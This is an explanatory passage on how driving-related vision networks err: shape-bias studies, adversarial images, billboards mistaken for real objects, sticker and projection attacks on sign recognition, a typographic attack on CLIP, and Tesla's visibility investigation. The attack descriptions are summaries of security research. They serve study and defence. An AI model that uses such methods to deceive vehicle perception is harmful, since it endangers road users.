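Models with higher shape scores have not reliably made more human-like errors. ViT-22B classified images by shape much more often than OpenCLIP did, but its errors matched people's slightly less well. Imagen had a higher shape score than people but closed only a small part of the remaining gap in kappa.

The last row suggests that Imagen succeeded because it shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before processing it, which removes fine detail. When Wolff and colleagues blurred the pictures they gave to OpenCLIP, without retraining it, its shape score rose from 60% to 96% and kappa rose from 0.28 to 0.37. With more blur, the shape score kept rising but kappa fell. The team's explanation is that human vision also loses fine detail when a picture appears for only 200 milliseconds. Part of the difference between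 people and networks may therefore have come from giving the networks a sharper picture.

Blurring also reduced OpenCLIP's accuracy from 78% to 72%. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because a network that makes no errors can't share any with people. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible kappa in this test is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%, and that this maximum falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares networks with ten observers, also found that higher accuracy did not bring closer agreement with people on silhouettes. This is mostly good for cars, because a detector doesn't need to share the errors of a person who glanced at the road for a fifth of a second.

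### Texture, or small pieces of shape?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) doubt that the test with the elephant-skinned cat reliably measures whether networks favour texture over shape. Their paper, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, identifies three faults in the test. The borrowed textures often contain recognisable pieces of the other object. They also cover the background, so the image contains far more texture than shape. And people answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

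Burgert and colleagues removed one clue at a time, instead of making the two compete, and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the squares. The twenty human participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. The figures are shares of each observer's accuracy on the original pictures.

| Change to the picture | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP |
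|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled in a 3 × 3 grid | 97% | 83% | 94% | 96% |
| Shuffled in a 6 × 6 grid | 76% | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| Texture smoothed away | 98% | 80% | 87% | 95% |
| Colour removed | 100% | 92% | 95% | 98% |

Cutting the picture into 36 squares reduced ResNet-50's performance far more than smoothing it, though smoothing should have had the largest effect if the network relied mainly on texture. This suggests that the network relied on local shapes, such as an ear or part of a wheel. Better training removed much of this weakness, and CLIP's results were very close to people's.

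These findings contradict the title of the 2018 paper more than its results. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when the picture was cut into nine pieces and shuffled, so it could evidently do without the overall outline. The small details it used instead could be called "texture" or "local shape", depending partly on how those terms are defined. The newer test also has weaknesses, because Burgert and colleagues mostly chose pictures that a ResNet-50 had labelled with high confidence, and shuffling creates artificial edges that could themselves confuse a network.

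Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add two objections to the shape score. First, many of the mixed pictures are unclear even to people. When 88 people identified the shapes and textures in them, agreement beyond chance was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Second, the score depends only on the ratio of shapes to textures identified. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets a shape score of 80%, the same as one that identifies 80% of shapes and 20% of textures. A score can therefore rise because a network has become worse at recognising textures, even if it is no better at recognising shapes.

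*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that the wording of a prompt can steer a vision-language model towards relying on shape or on texture, so the same model's shape-bias score can change with the prompt.

### Can people guess the machine's answer?

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often tell which label AlexNet had given to pictures like the wavy lines it labelled a starfish. The starfish picture had seemed to be the clearest evidence that networks and people recognise things differently, but they pointed out that hardly anyone had tested people on such pictures. They showed 200 people 48 of these pictures, pairing AlexNet's label for each with a label taken from another picture, and asked which was AlexNet's. People were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

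People could have picked AlexNet's label from colour alone, by preferring "bagel" to "pinwheel" for a golden blob. So Zhou and Firestone also asked people to choose between AlexNet's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel", and most people still did better than chance. In another version, people chose from all 48 labels at once. The results were similar when the researchers didn't mention a machine and asked, "What is this?"

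In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data and reached a very different conclusion. Zhou and Firestone had mainly reported how many people beat chance. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person could beat chance by matching AlexNet only twice. By this measure, 45% of blindfolded people would count as agreeing with the network. Dujmović and colleagues instead calculated the average share of pictures on which people and the network agreed.

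| Task | People who beat chance | Average agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| One of 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| One of eight pictures resembling television static | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |

Both columns are correct, but they measure different things. People's choices were weakly related to AlexNet's. None of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels agreed with AlexNet on most of the pictures.

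Dujmović and colleagues then tested what the remaining agreement depended on. One picture, which AlexNet had labelled a volcano, contains a bright orange curve. They asked people to choose between volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp, all of which fit an orange curve. Across ten pictures with similar sets of labels, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance. With random labels, they agreed 49.8% of the time. People had apparently used the colours and curves to rule out unlikely answers, while the network had given one label out of 1,000 more than 99% confidence. The researchers also produced new pictures that fooled a network but on which people agreed with it no more often than chance.

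The evidence for some overlap between networks and human vision is better for barely visible changes to ordinary photographs. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) added a stage to the networks that imitates the first steps of human vision, then made changes that fooled many networks at once. The changes also influenced people's answers when people had very little time to look.

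Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two altered copies of a photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, when neither showed one. The researchers had altered one copy to make a network answer "cat", and people chose that copy more often than chance would predict. This was a slight bias in a forced choice, and people did not mistake the photograph for a cat the way a network would.

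### What counts as a fair test

The dispute over the wavy lines is part of a larger one about how well neural networks model human vision. In 2022 Jeffrey Bowers, one of the researchers who reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data, and a large group of colleagues argued that they model it poorly. They wrote that a network can predict people's answers on a collection of photographs while using quite different features from the ones people use. In their view, only controlled experiments, in which researchers change one feature at a time, can show whether a network uses the same features as people, and in such experiments networks often behave unlike people.

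A reply, *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (2023), accepts the need for controlled experiments but argues that a successful model must also explain ordinary observations. Another, *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023), attributes the networks' problems to how researchers train them. The ResNet-50 results partly support the second view, since the same design became much more like people after different training.

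Chaz Firestone objects mainly to the tests. According to *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, he distinguishes performance, which is what an observer does in a particular test, from competence, which is what the observer is capable of. Researchers often test people and machines in different ways, so a difference in performance may not reflect a difference in competence. For example, a person can say that the pictures of static show nothing, but AlexNet has to pick one of its labels. If people also had to pick one, their answers might look nearly as strange.

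*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) discusses a case where the choice of pictures determined the result. In 2016, Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs little by little until most people could no longer name the object. At that point, a tiny further crop reduced the share of people who got it right by 71 percentage points on average, compared with 14 points for algorithms. Ullman's team, which had searched for the crops where people fail, concluded that human vision uses features that the algorithms lack. When later researchers searched instead for the crops where a network fails, the network's accuracy dropped by a fairly large amount and people's by a small one.

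Unequal test conditions don't fully explain the difference between people and networks. In the shuffling experiment, both had the same pictures and categories, and the basic ResNet-50 still lost far more accuracy than people did. The best-supported conclusion is that the networks of the 2010s recognised objects differently from people, by relying heavily on small details, and that newer training has removed much of that difference, though the remaining errors are still unlike those people make.

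Some researchers now try to make networks more human-like. People group a dog and a fish together as animals even though they look different, but networks often fail to capture such broad groupings. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, trained one model to imitate people's judgements of which pictures are alike, then used it to adjust other networks. The adjusted networks matched people's judgements more closely and performed better on unfamiliar pictures.

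Ordinary training may already bring networks partway toward human perception. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025) found that when these models rate how similar pairs of natural objects are, their ratings vary along much the same dimensions as people's. *MAME*, a 2026 study of image changes that people can't notice, found that networks and people matched well on high-level features but not on low-level ones, such as fine patterns of light and dark. The low-level mismatch would fit the existence of adversarial examples. However, similarity ratings don't test for errors, and a network that groups a truck with a bus, as people do, can still miss a truck lying on its side.

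### What a driver has that these tests leave out

The Tübingen team showed people each still picture for only 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise. These conditions are unlike driving, but they limit feedback, the signals that travel from later stages of vision in the brain back to earlier ones and help people work out difficult scenes. Signals travel only forwards in most of the networks tested, so limiting feedback in people makes the comparison more equal. Geirhos and colleagues therefore warn that people might score higher with more time.

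It is not clear that adding feedback connections to a network would help. CORnet-S has them, but it made almost the same errors as ResNet-50, which does not. Funke and colleagues also found that a network may not need feedback for a visual reasoning task that earlier researchers thought required it.

With more time, people can also move their eyes. The test pictures were 3 degrees wide, about the angle a standing adult's height takes up at 32 metres. A driver has to search a much wider scene and must keep moving their eyes, because people see fine detail only near the centre of gaze. Wolff and colleagues left out longer viewing times partly because people then look at several parts of a picture and begin to reason about it, and the few errors they still make are often lapses of attention. Driving involves that kind of reasoning. A driver puzzled by a shape at the roadside can look again a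 second later, when a car travelling at 54 km/h is 15 metres closer.

Drivers also use movement and expectations. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that drivers looking for pedestrians can't separate what they see from their own knowledge of how pedestrians behave. In Tempe, an attentive driver would have expected someone walking into the road to keep walking, whatever the person was pushing.

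A working car also has some of these advantages, because it tracks objects and often has lidar. The experiments on still pictures compare one component of a perception system with a person who lacks most of what drivers use. They can help explain why a network gives a strange label, but they don't show whether a car or a person would notice more on a real road.

People also fail in ways that these tests hardly measure. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, people watched a video and counted the passes between basketball players. About half did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the middle of the scene. Road-safety researchers describe a similar kind of crash, in which a driver looks towards an approaching motorcycle and pulls out in front of it anyway. In both cases, the observers failed to notice something easy to recognise because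 their attention was elsewhere.

A network processes every frame in full, without the lapses that boredom and tiredness cause in drivers. However, additional frames may help a network less than a second look helps a driver, because the network can miss the same unfamiliar object in every frame.

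## 2018 to 2026: misread signs and lights, and pictures taken for real things

Tests that compare networks with people score both on naming what a picture shows. By that standard, a network that labels a stop sign on a billboard "stop sign" is correct. But a driver also has to know that the sign is part of an advertisement and doesn't apply to traffic. Cars have mistakenly braked for such pictures, and researchers have deliberately caused similar errors.

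### The moon, a billboard and a lorry full of traffic lights

On 23 July 2021, a Tesla owner named Jordan Nelson posted a video of his car repeatedly identifying a low moon as a yellow traffic light. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Feature Mistakes Moon For Yellow Traffic Light* quotes his complaint that the car "wanted to keep slowing down". He later explained that it had hesitated but not slowed drastically, according to Automology's *Tesla’s Autopilot Thought the Moon was a Yellow Traffic Light*. His description is the only evidence of how much the car responded. Some slowing would be expected from the car's design, since Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a page of the owner's manual, describes a test-stage feature that tries to stop at all traffic lights and may stop even at green ones.

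In April 2021, Andy Weedman's Tesla Model 3 kept braking hard in the middle of a road while Autopilot was on. Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder* attributes the braking to a billboard about stopping for school buses, which included a picture of a stop sign. Weedman filmed the car stopping for it. In *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon*, Levin collected similar reports from owners, including some about Burger King signs. The Burger King cases are ordinary misclassifications, because those signs don't contain a stop sign.

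A Model 3 driver travelling at more than 80 mph filmed the car's display as it showed a steady stream of traffic lights coming down the road. Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?* reports that the driver later revealed the lorry ahead was carrying real traffic lights, which were switched off. The detector had labelled them correctly, but the software apparently placed each one at a fixed spot on the road. The video is not evidence that the car braked, and with the lamps off there was no red or yellow light to stop for.

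In November 2018, a roadside facial recognition system in the Chinese city of Ningbo flagged Dong Mingzhu, who chaired the appliance maker Gree Electric, for crossing against a red light. Tang (2018), citing the local police, reported for Caixin that the system had recognized her face in an advertisement on the side of a bus and mistaken the picture for the real person.

Cars can make the same mistake, and it has led to at least one crash. In May 2024, the Chinese carmaker Li Auto confirmed that the software in one of its L9 cars had mistaken a picture of a truck on a roadside billboard for a real truck. The car braked on a motorway, and the vehicle behind ran into it. Wu (2024), in *Smart Driving Error Led to Rear-End Shunt, China’s Li Auto Says*, adds that police held the L9's owner fully responsible, and that another Li Auto model had braked for a picture of a runner a year earlier.

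The Autopian's *SUV With Emergency Braking Mistakes Billboard Ad For Real Car* puts the L9's speed at just under 50 mph and presents the crash as a failure of cameras, radar and lidar together. Lidar's role is doubtful, because the article mentions that cheaper versions of the L9 have no lidar, and Wu identifies the car as an L9 Pro, which appears to be one of those versions.

A car can read a sign or signal correctly and still respond wrongly. In February 2023, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with its Full Self-Driving Beta software. Fortune (2023) reported that the recall notice mentioned cars that did not stop completely at stop signs, entered junctions on a yellow light or responded too little to changes in the speed limit. A car that slows for a stop sign and then rolls past it has probably detected the sign, so the fault more likely lies in its driving decisions.

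### Why a picture passes for the real thing

A photograph of a stop sign contains the same red octagon and white letters as a real sign, so a detector gives it a high score. The network also receives some information from outside the box, as the pasted-elephant experiments showed, but training does little to teach it to use that information here, because nearly every red octagon in ordinary driving footage is a working sign and the label set has no entry for "picture of a stop sign". This is the opposite of the error with cows on beaches, which networks missed because they relied too much on the background.

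Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022), in *bAdvertisement*, tested the Mobileye 630 PRO, a windscreen camera that warns the driver but does not control the car. The camera accepted road signs projected in colours that no real sign has, and signs projected onto the leaves of a tree. In another test, it read two numbers in a lottery advertisement as speed limits. The researchers had changed one number to match a limit that the device recognises, but the other was unaltered, so an ordinary advertisement could cause the same error.

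Several kinds of extra information can expose a picture, but none works in every case. One is size. A single image gives only the angle that an object fills, and a 75-centimetre stop sign at 50 metres fills the same angle as a 3-metre picture of one at 200 metres. Movement separates them:

- After the car has driven 25 metres, the real sign is 25 metres away and looks twice as wide.
- The picture is 175 metres away and looks only 14% wider.

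The moon is an extreme case. It looks about as wide as a 30-centimetre traffic lamp 34 metres away. After the car drove 17 metres closer, the lamp would look twice as wide, but the moon would look the same size. A system that compares frames over a second or two could recognise that the moon is not a traffic light, unless it responds first.

Depth measurements help distinguish pictures of solid objects from the objects themselves. Lidar would measure a pictured truck as a flat panel beside the road, several metres off the ground. Depth helps less with signs, because real signs are flat too. A map of known signs and lights would have excluded the school-bus billboard, but it can't list a stop sign that a road worker has just put up. The traffic lights on the lorry had the right size and depth and looked steady from frame to frame, but their speed of 80 mph distinguished them from installed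 traffic lights.

A car that ignores every sign missing from its map will not react to some phantom signs but will also miss some real ones. Designers make the same trade-off between misses and false alarms when they set a detector's threshold.

### Projected figures

In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues used "phantom" for a picture without depth that a driver-assistance system treats as real. They projected a human figure onto a closed road in front of a Tesla Model X, which detected a pedestrian and slowed from 18 mph to 14 mph. They also showed a stop sign for a fraction of a second in a video advertisement on a roadside screen, and the car stopped in the middle of the road. A Mobileye camera issued false notifications in similar tests.

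The Tesla had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which should have found nothing where the figure appeared. The researchers suspect that the car follows a "better safe than sorry" policy and responds to an object even if only the camera detects it. Tesla has not confirmed this. If the researchers are right, the car followed a different rule here than in the Delray Beach crash, where emergency braking required the camera and the radar to agree.

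As a defence, the team built a checker in which four small networks separately assessed a detected sign's brightness, surroundings, surface and apparent depth, and a fifth model combined their results. At a setting that produced no false alarms on the test images, the checker caught 99.4% of phantoms. The researchers trained it on projections they had filmed themselves, so its performance on other kinds of picture is less certain.

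### Stickers on stop signs

Stickers can turn a real sign into an adversarial example. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes stop signs altered with what might pass for graffiti or a faded print. The changes were meant to make a classifier label them as speed limit signs, though people still saw stop signs.

The researchers used two classifiers they had built. One, trained on 17 kinds of American sign, labelled 91% of its test images correctly. The other, trained on German signs with American stop signs added, labelled 95.7% correctly. The table gives the share of images that the classifiers mislabelled as the sign the researchers had chosen.

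| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Camera standing still | Camera in a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster over the whole sign | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American signs | 67% | – |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | American signs | 100% | 85% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

These high rates came under conditions that favoured the attack. The researchers knew every detail of the networks, and they cropped each image to the sign by hand. When they cropped less precisely, the abstract stickers produced the chosen label about 70% of the time on one network and 60% on the other. The moving car carried a phone camera and went no faster than 20 mph, and no vehicle acted on the labels. The wrong label often had only slightly more confidence than the right one. From one position, the first classifier gave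 "speed limit 45" 37% of its confidence and "stop" 31%, so a rule that rejects uncertain answers might have caught the error.

Results for object detectors were mixed. Jiajun Lu and colleagues reported in 2017 that altered signs did not fool the ones they tested. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledged this result, then developed a version of their attack that did work on a detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed limit signs had consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving.

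### The same attacks on cars that people can buy

One successful test on one system does not show how many other cars are vulnerable. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which they presented at a security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 and tested three published attacks meant to stop a car from recognising a sign, including the method from the stop-sign experiments.

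The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they designed each altered sign to fool one of two publicly available detectors and relied on it to fool the cars' own networks too. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, giving five pairings of car and sign type. Testing each pairing with three attacks and two detectors made 30 combinations. The researchers drove past each altered sign three times, at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park, and checked whether the car displayed the sign to the driver.

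In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognised the altered sign every time; in the other two, both involving the same car and stop signs, it failed every time. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original researchers tried the same attacks on networks they had not been designed for. The attacks succeeded in two of the 12 stop-sign combinations and none of the 18 speed-limit combinations, so the overall average does not show how serious the weakness was in one car.

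Commercial networks differ from public ones in their design and training data, which probably explains the gap. An altered sign may exploit a pattern that the car's network never learned. Poor copies of the attacks don't explain the gap. None of the original teams had published its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three methods, but their versions worked about as well as the originals, or better, on the networks the original teams had targeted.

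The researchers also found that three of the four cars kept signs in memory. They showed a car a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. The car still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking drops a hidden object within about three seconds.

This memory makes hiding a sign much harder. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a stop sign, and the stickers work 90% of the time. To hide the sign, they have to work all ten times, and the probability of that is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If they work half the time, it falls to 0.1%. Real chances are not independent, because stickers that work at 30 metres probably also work at 29, so the probability would fall less steeply. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, some attacks with published success rates of 50 to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even against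 a network that the attacker knew completely.

For a false sign, memory has the opposite effect. If a car mistakes a picture for a stop sign only 10% of the time, it has a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten tries, and it then remembers a sign that doesn't exist. A car designed to remember signs may therefore resist stickers but be more easily misled by billboards.

Memory can't explain every failed attack, though, because the only car without it resisted all of them, while two attacks fooled a car that had it. The results also come from very few models. Wang and colleagues estimate that the results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts all sales by five brands, and the researchers tested only one model from each of four.

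### Words that change a label

Networks trained on text as well as images can read, so written words can also make them mislabel an object. In a demonstration OpenAI published in 2021, its CLIP network labelled an apple as an iPod when a piece of paper with the word "iPod" was attached to it. CLIP had learned from captioned web pictures, where writing on an object is usually a good clue to what the object is.

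Some cars, including Waymo's, now use a vision-language model to handle rare scenes. A car has to obey a temporary sign that reads "road closed", so developers can't simply train the model to ignore writing. The model must distinguish instructions to drivers from words on a poster or a T-shirt. The apple demonstration used a classifier on a single photograph, so it doesn't show that a printed word would change how a car drives.

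### Flashing emergency lights

Teslas with Autopilot on have hit parked police cars, fire engines and ambulances in at least 16 documented crashes. Driver distraction was a primary cause, but it doesn't explain why the Teslas failed to brake. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the emergency vehicles' flashing lights could have made them harder to detect.

Researchers used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a car fitted with red and blue emergency lights, which were off for 15 seconds and then on for 15. They ran four widely used detectors on the recording. With the lights off, the detectors reported a car with more than 90% confidence. With the lights on, confidence rose and fell with the flashes, and for three of the detectors it dropped below 40%. In one pair of frames, it went from 98% to 3%. A driving system that ignored detections below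 50% confidence would have lost the car in some frames and found it again in others. Adding tracking software did not solve the problem, which occurred mainly in the dark.

The researchers had no access to Tesla's detector, and they warn that the real causes of the crashes may differ. Their experiment shows that common detectors can fail on the camera's images, so the lights are a plausible but unproven contributor to the crashes. Earlence Fernandes, who worked on the stop-sign stickers but not on this study, called the research "sound" in Ben-Gurion University's *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car’s Automated Driving System* and compared the effect to a person being dazzled.

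NHTSA told Feldman and colleagues that it knew of driver-assistance systems that had responded badly to flashing emergency lights. Tesla replied that its programme for reporting security flaws did not cover deliberate changes to a car's surroundings. Police cars use such lights every night, though an attacker could use them too. The team's remedy, which includes retraining detectors on pictures of emergency vehicles, raised average confidence by 20 percentage points for two detectors and ran fast enough for a moving car.

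### The painted wall

In March 2025, the YouTube presenter and former NASA engineer Mark Rober drove a Tesla Model Y at a wall painted to look like the road ahead, as in a Road Runner cartoon. *Tesla’s Autopilot Fooled by Wile E. Coyote, Engineer Mark Rober* (Rivard, 2025) reports that the Tesla went through the wall, while a Lexus with lidar stopped. Unlike in the billboard cases, the Tesla's software failed to detect a real obstacle and treated the wall as empty road.

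Some viewers accused Rober of faking the test or of favouring a lidar company. He published unedited footage, in which Autopilot switches off 17 frames before the impact, and told critics that he had not touched the pedals, according to NDTV. The switch-off matters less than the argument about it suggests, because the car was already too close to stop. At 30 frames a second and 40 mph, it was about 10 metres from the wall, and stopping from that speed takes about 23 metres even under hard braking.

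A more useful objection was that Rober should have tested Full Self-Driving (Supervised) instead of Autopilot, the older and simpler system. According to the blog Brad Ideas, nobody should expect Autopilot to handle such a wall, though one of its readers asked about the many older Teslas still on the road. Carscoops reported that another Tesla owner, Kyle Paul, then repeated the test with the newer system. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v13 passes the ‘painted wall test’ while FSD v12 fails* (2025) reports that version 12 failed on a Model Y with an older computer and that version 13 passed.

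The site is sympathetic to Tesla, but it reported both the failure and the success. Together, the tests suggest that cameras alone can detect a painted wall, and that some Teslas sold to the public could not. They don't show how reliably version 13 would detect another wall, in other light or at a higher speed.

### Has an attack caused a crash?

No publicly known crash has resulted from someone deliberately deceiving a car's perception system in any of these ways. In January 2020, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues wrote that attacks of this kind had "not yet been encountered in the wild". They thought one reason was that an attacker usually has to visit the scene and risks being identified. A projector or hacked screen would lower that risk and leave no sticker for investigators to find, so an attack could go unrecognised unless the car saved its camera images.

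Someone who wants to cause a crash also has easier methods, such as removing the stop sign, which would endanger human drivers too. A picture of a truck beside a motorway caused the Li Auto crash without any attacker being involved.

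## 2021 to 2026: glare, fog, smoke and reflections, and the choice between cameras and several sensors

Weather can hide a vehicle from a camera. On 28 November 2023, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian in poor visibility while its Full Self-Driving software (FSD) was on. The US regulator NHTSA has since identified eight similar crashes. FSD uses only cameras to detect what is on the road, while the driverless taxis of Waymo and Amazon's Zoox also use lidar and radar. Those sensors keep working in some conditions that blind a camera, but they also make errors.

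### What each sensor loses

Every pixel in a camera has a maximum reading. When low sun shines into the lens, a whole area of the image can reach that maximum, and the image then contains no trace of a car there. At night, so little light arrives from beyond the headlights' range that random noise can hide a dark object. Fog, dust and smoke scatter light on its way to the lens, so distant objects fade into the background.

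Lidar works in the dark, and low sun adds only some noise. In fog, its pulses cross the fog twice, and some droplets reflect light back, which produces false points in mid-air. Radar waves are about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet, and mostly pass through fog, dust and smoke. But radar gives little detail, and may detect something large ahead without showing whether it is a lorry or an overhead sign.

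| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | Can lose whole areas of the image | Some extra noise | Unaffected |
| Darkness | Loses detail beyond the headlights | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Fog, dust, smoke | Loses contrast with distance | Loses range, gains false points | Mostly unaffected |
| Heavy rain | Blur from drops in the air and on the lens | Weaker returns, false points | Some loss of range |

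A standard approximation shows how quickly fog takes effect. If visibility is V metres, a dark object at distance d keeps a fraction exp(−3d/V) of its clear-air contrast. A lidar pulse travels out and back, so the fraction of it that survives is the square of that. With 100 metres of visibility:

- At 25 metres, the camera keeps 47% of the contrast and the lidar 22% of its pulse.
- At 50 metres, the camera keeps 22% and the lidar 5%.

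These figures don't show that lidar is the worse sensor, because lidar can detect very weak pulses. But both sensors lose most of their signal within 50 metres, and a car at 80 km/h needs more than that to react and stop.

### How a hidden vehicle becomes an empty road

The detector gives a faint vehicle low scores, and once they fall below its threshold, the output is the same as for an empty lane. Tracking can bridge a short gap by assuming the vehicle continues as before, but if the gap lasts too long, the tracker deletes the track.

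An ordinary detector has no output that means "the view is too poor to tell", so developers have to add a separate monitor that estimates whether the images are good enough to drive on. If the car has only cameras, the monitor must rely mainly on the images themselves. If the car also has radar, the monitor can check for a strong radar return with no matching object in the image, which suggests that the camera has missed something.

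### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla

Tesla began switching to cameras alone in mid-2021 and developed a monitor of this kind, which NHTSA calls a degradation detection system. On 17 October 2024, the agency opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which Teslas with FSD on had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One was the crash that killed the pedestrian, and another caused an injury.

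On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, including newer models. This step could lead to a recall, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Transport Topics. The number of crashes had risen to nine, still with one death. In 2024 the agency had asked whether FSD reacted appropriately to poor visibility. It now focused more narrowly on whether the degradation detection system recognises poor visibility and warns the driver in time.

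The evidence so far suggests that Tesla's FSD often fails to warn drivers in time when its cameras are impaired. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the agency's investigation, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

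A last-moment warning is of little use. A driver travelling at 65 mph (29 metres a second) who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs 104 metres to stop. To avoid a stationary vehicle by braking, the driver needs the alert at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach the vehicle.

Tesla submitted its report on the fatal crash on 27 June 2024 and started developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That is a weaker claim than that it would have prevented them, and it implies that the update would probably have made no difference in the other six. In the notice opening the second stage, NHTSA wrote that it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it. NHTSA's concern covers the updated system as well as the original.

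The count of nine may be too low. Tesla described limitations in its data and labelling that prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD on, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related. Determining whether FSD is worse than a human driver in fog or glare would also require the number of miles each drives in those conditions.

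### Tesla's position and the July 2026 letter

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that a breakthrough it called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. The name suggests that the network receives raw brightness readings instead of a picture processed for viewing. This could help, because such processing can discard small differences between very bright areas. But raw readings can't recover a vehicle from pixels that have already reached their maximum, or restore light that dust scattered before it reached the lens.

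In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA asks for test results on photon counting, the versions of FSD that use it, and an assessment of whether photon counting would have improved detection in each crash. NHTSA also asks for everything related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had already handed over, which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw radar preventing failures, but the public letter doesn't describe the document's contents, so we can't tell from it whether that person was right.

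Other requests concern what drivers know. NHTSA asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. The letter also lists 15 public statements for Tesla to defend or correct, including a company post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Elon Musk's reply that it "can operate in all conditions". Musk was answering someone who had written that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

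The agency also asked for the thresholds and error counts of two versions of Tesla's "vision failsafe", and for the number of training examples that show fog, glare or dust. This monitor evidently involves the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as an object detector. Suppose visibility is poor in 100 of every 10,000 minutes of driving. A monitor that detects 95% of those minutes and raises a false alarm in 2% of the others will give:

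- Correct alerts: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- False alerts: 0.02 × 9,900 = 198

With these invented figures, about two in three alerts would be false, and drivers would soon learn to ignore them. A company could have an honest reason for making such an alert less intrusive, and the agency asked whether Tesla had one.

Tesla had until 12 August to answer or face penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation. No recall or closure appears to have followed by early December 2026, and any answers Tesla has given are not widely known.

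### Stop signs in simulated fog

Simulators let researchers rerun the same road in different weather, which crash investigators can't do. For *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sent a virtual car towards a stop sign at 30 mph. They varied the cloud, rain, fog and the sun's height and direction, and partly hid the sign behind other objects. They tested 972 combinations, then another 1,056 that included more extreme weather.

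Five widely used camera detectors processed each scene. The test required their average confidence in the stop sign to reach 75% before the car came within 25.55 metres of it, the car's stopping distance on a dry road. The researchers counted any confidence below 20% as zero. For example, if four detectors had 90% confidence and the fifth missed the sign, the average would be 72% and the scene would fail.

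The detectors passed in a large share of the scenes. Fog, low sun and night reduced performance the most, and hiding part of the sign delayed recognition further. Vassilev and colleagues found a similar loss of performance when they drove a real car with a camera in a smaller set of tests.

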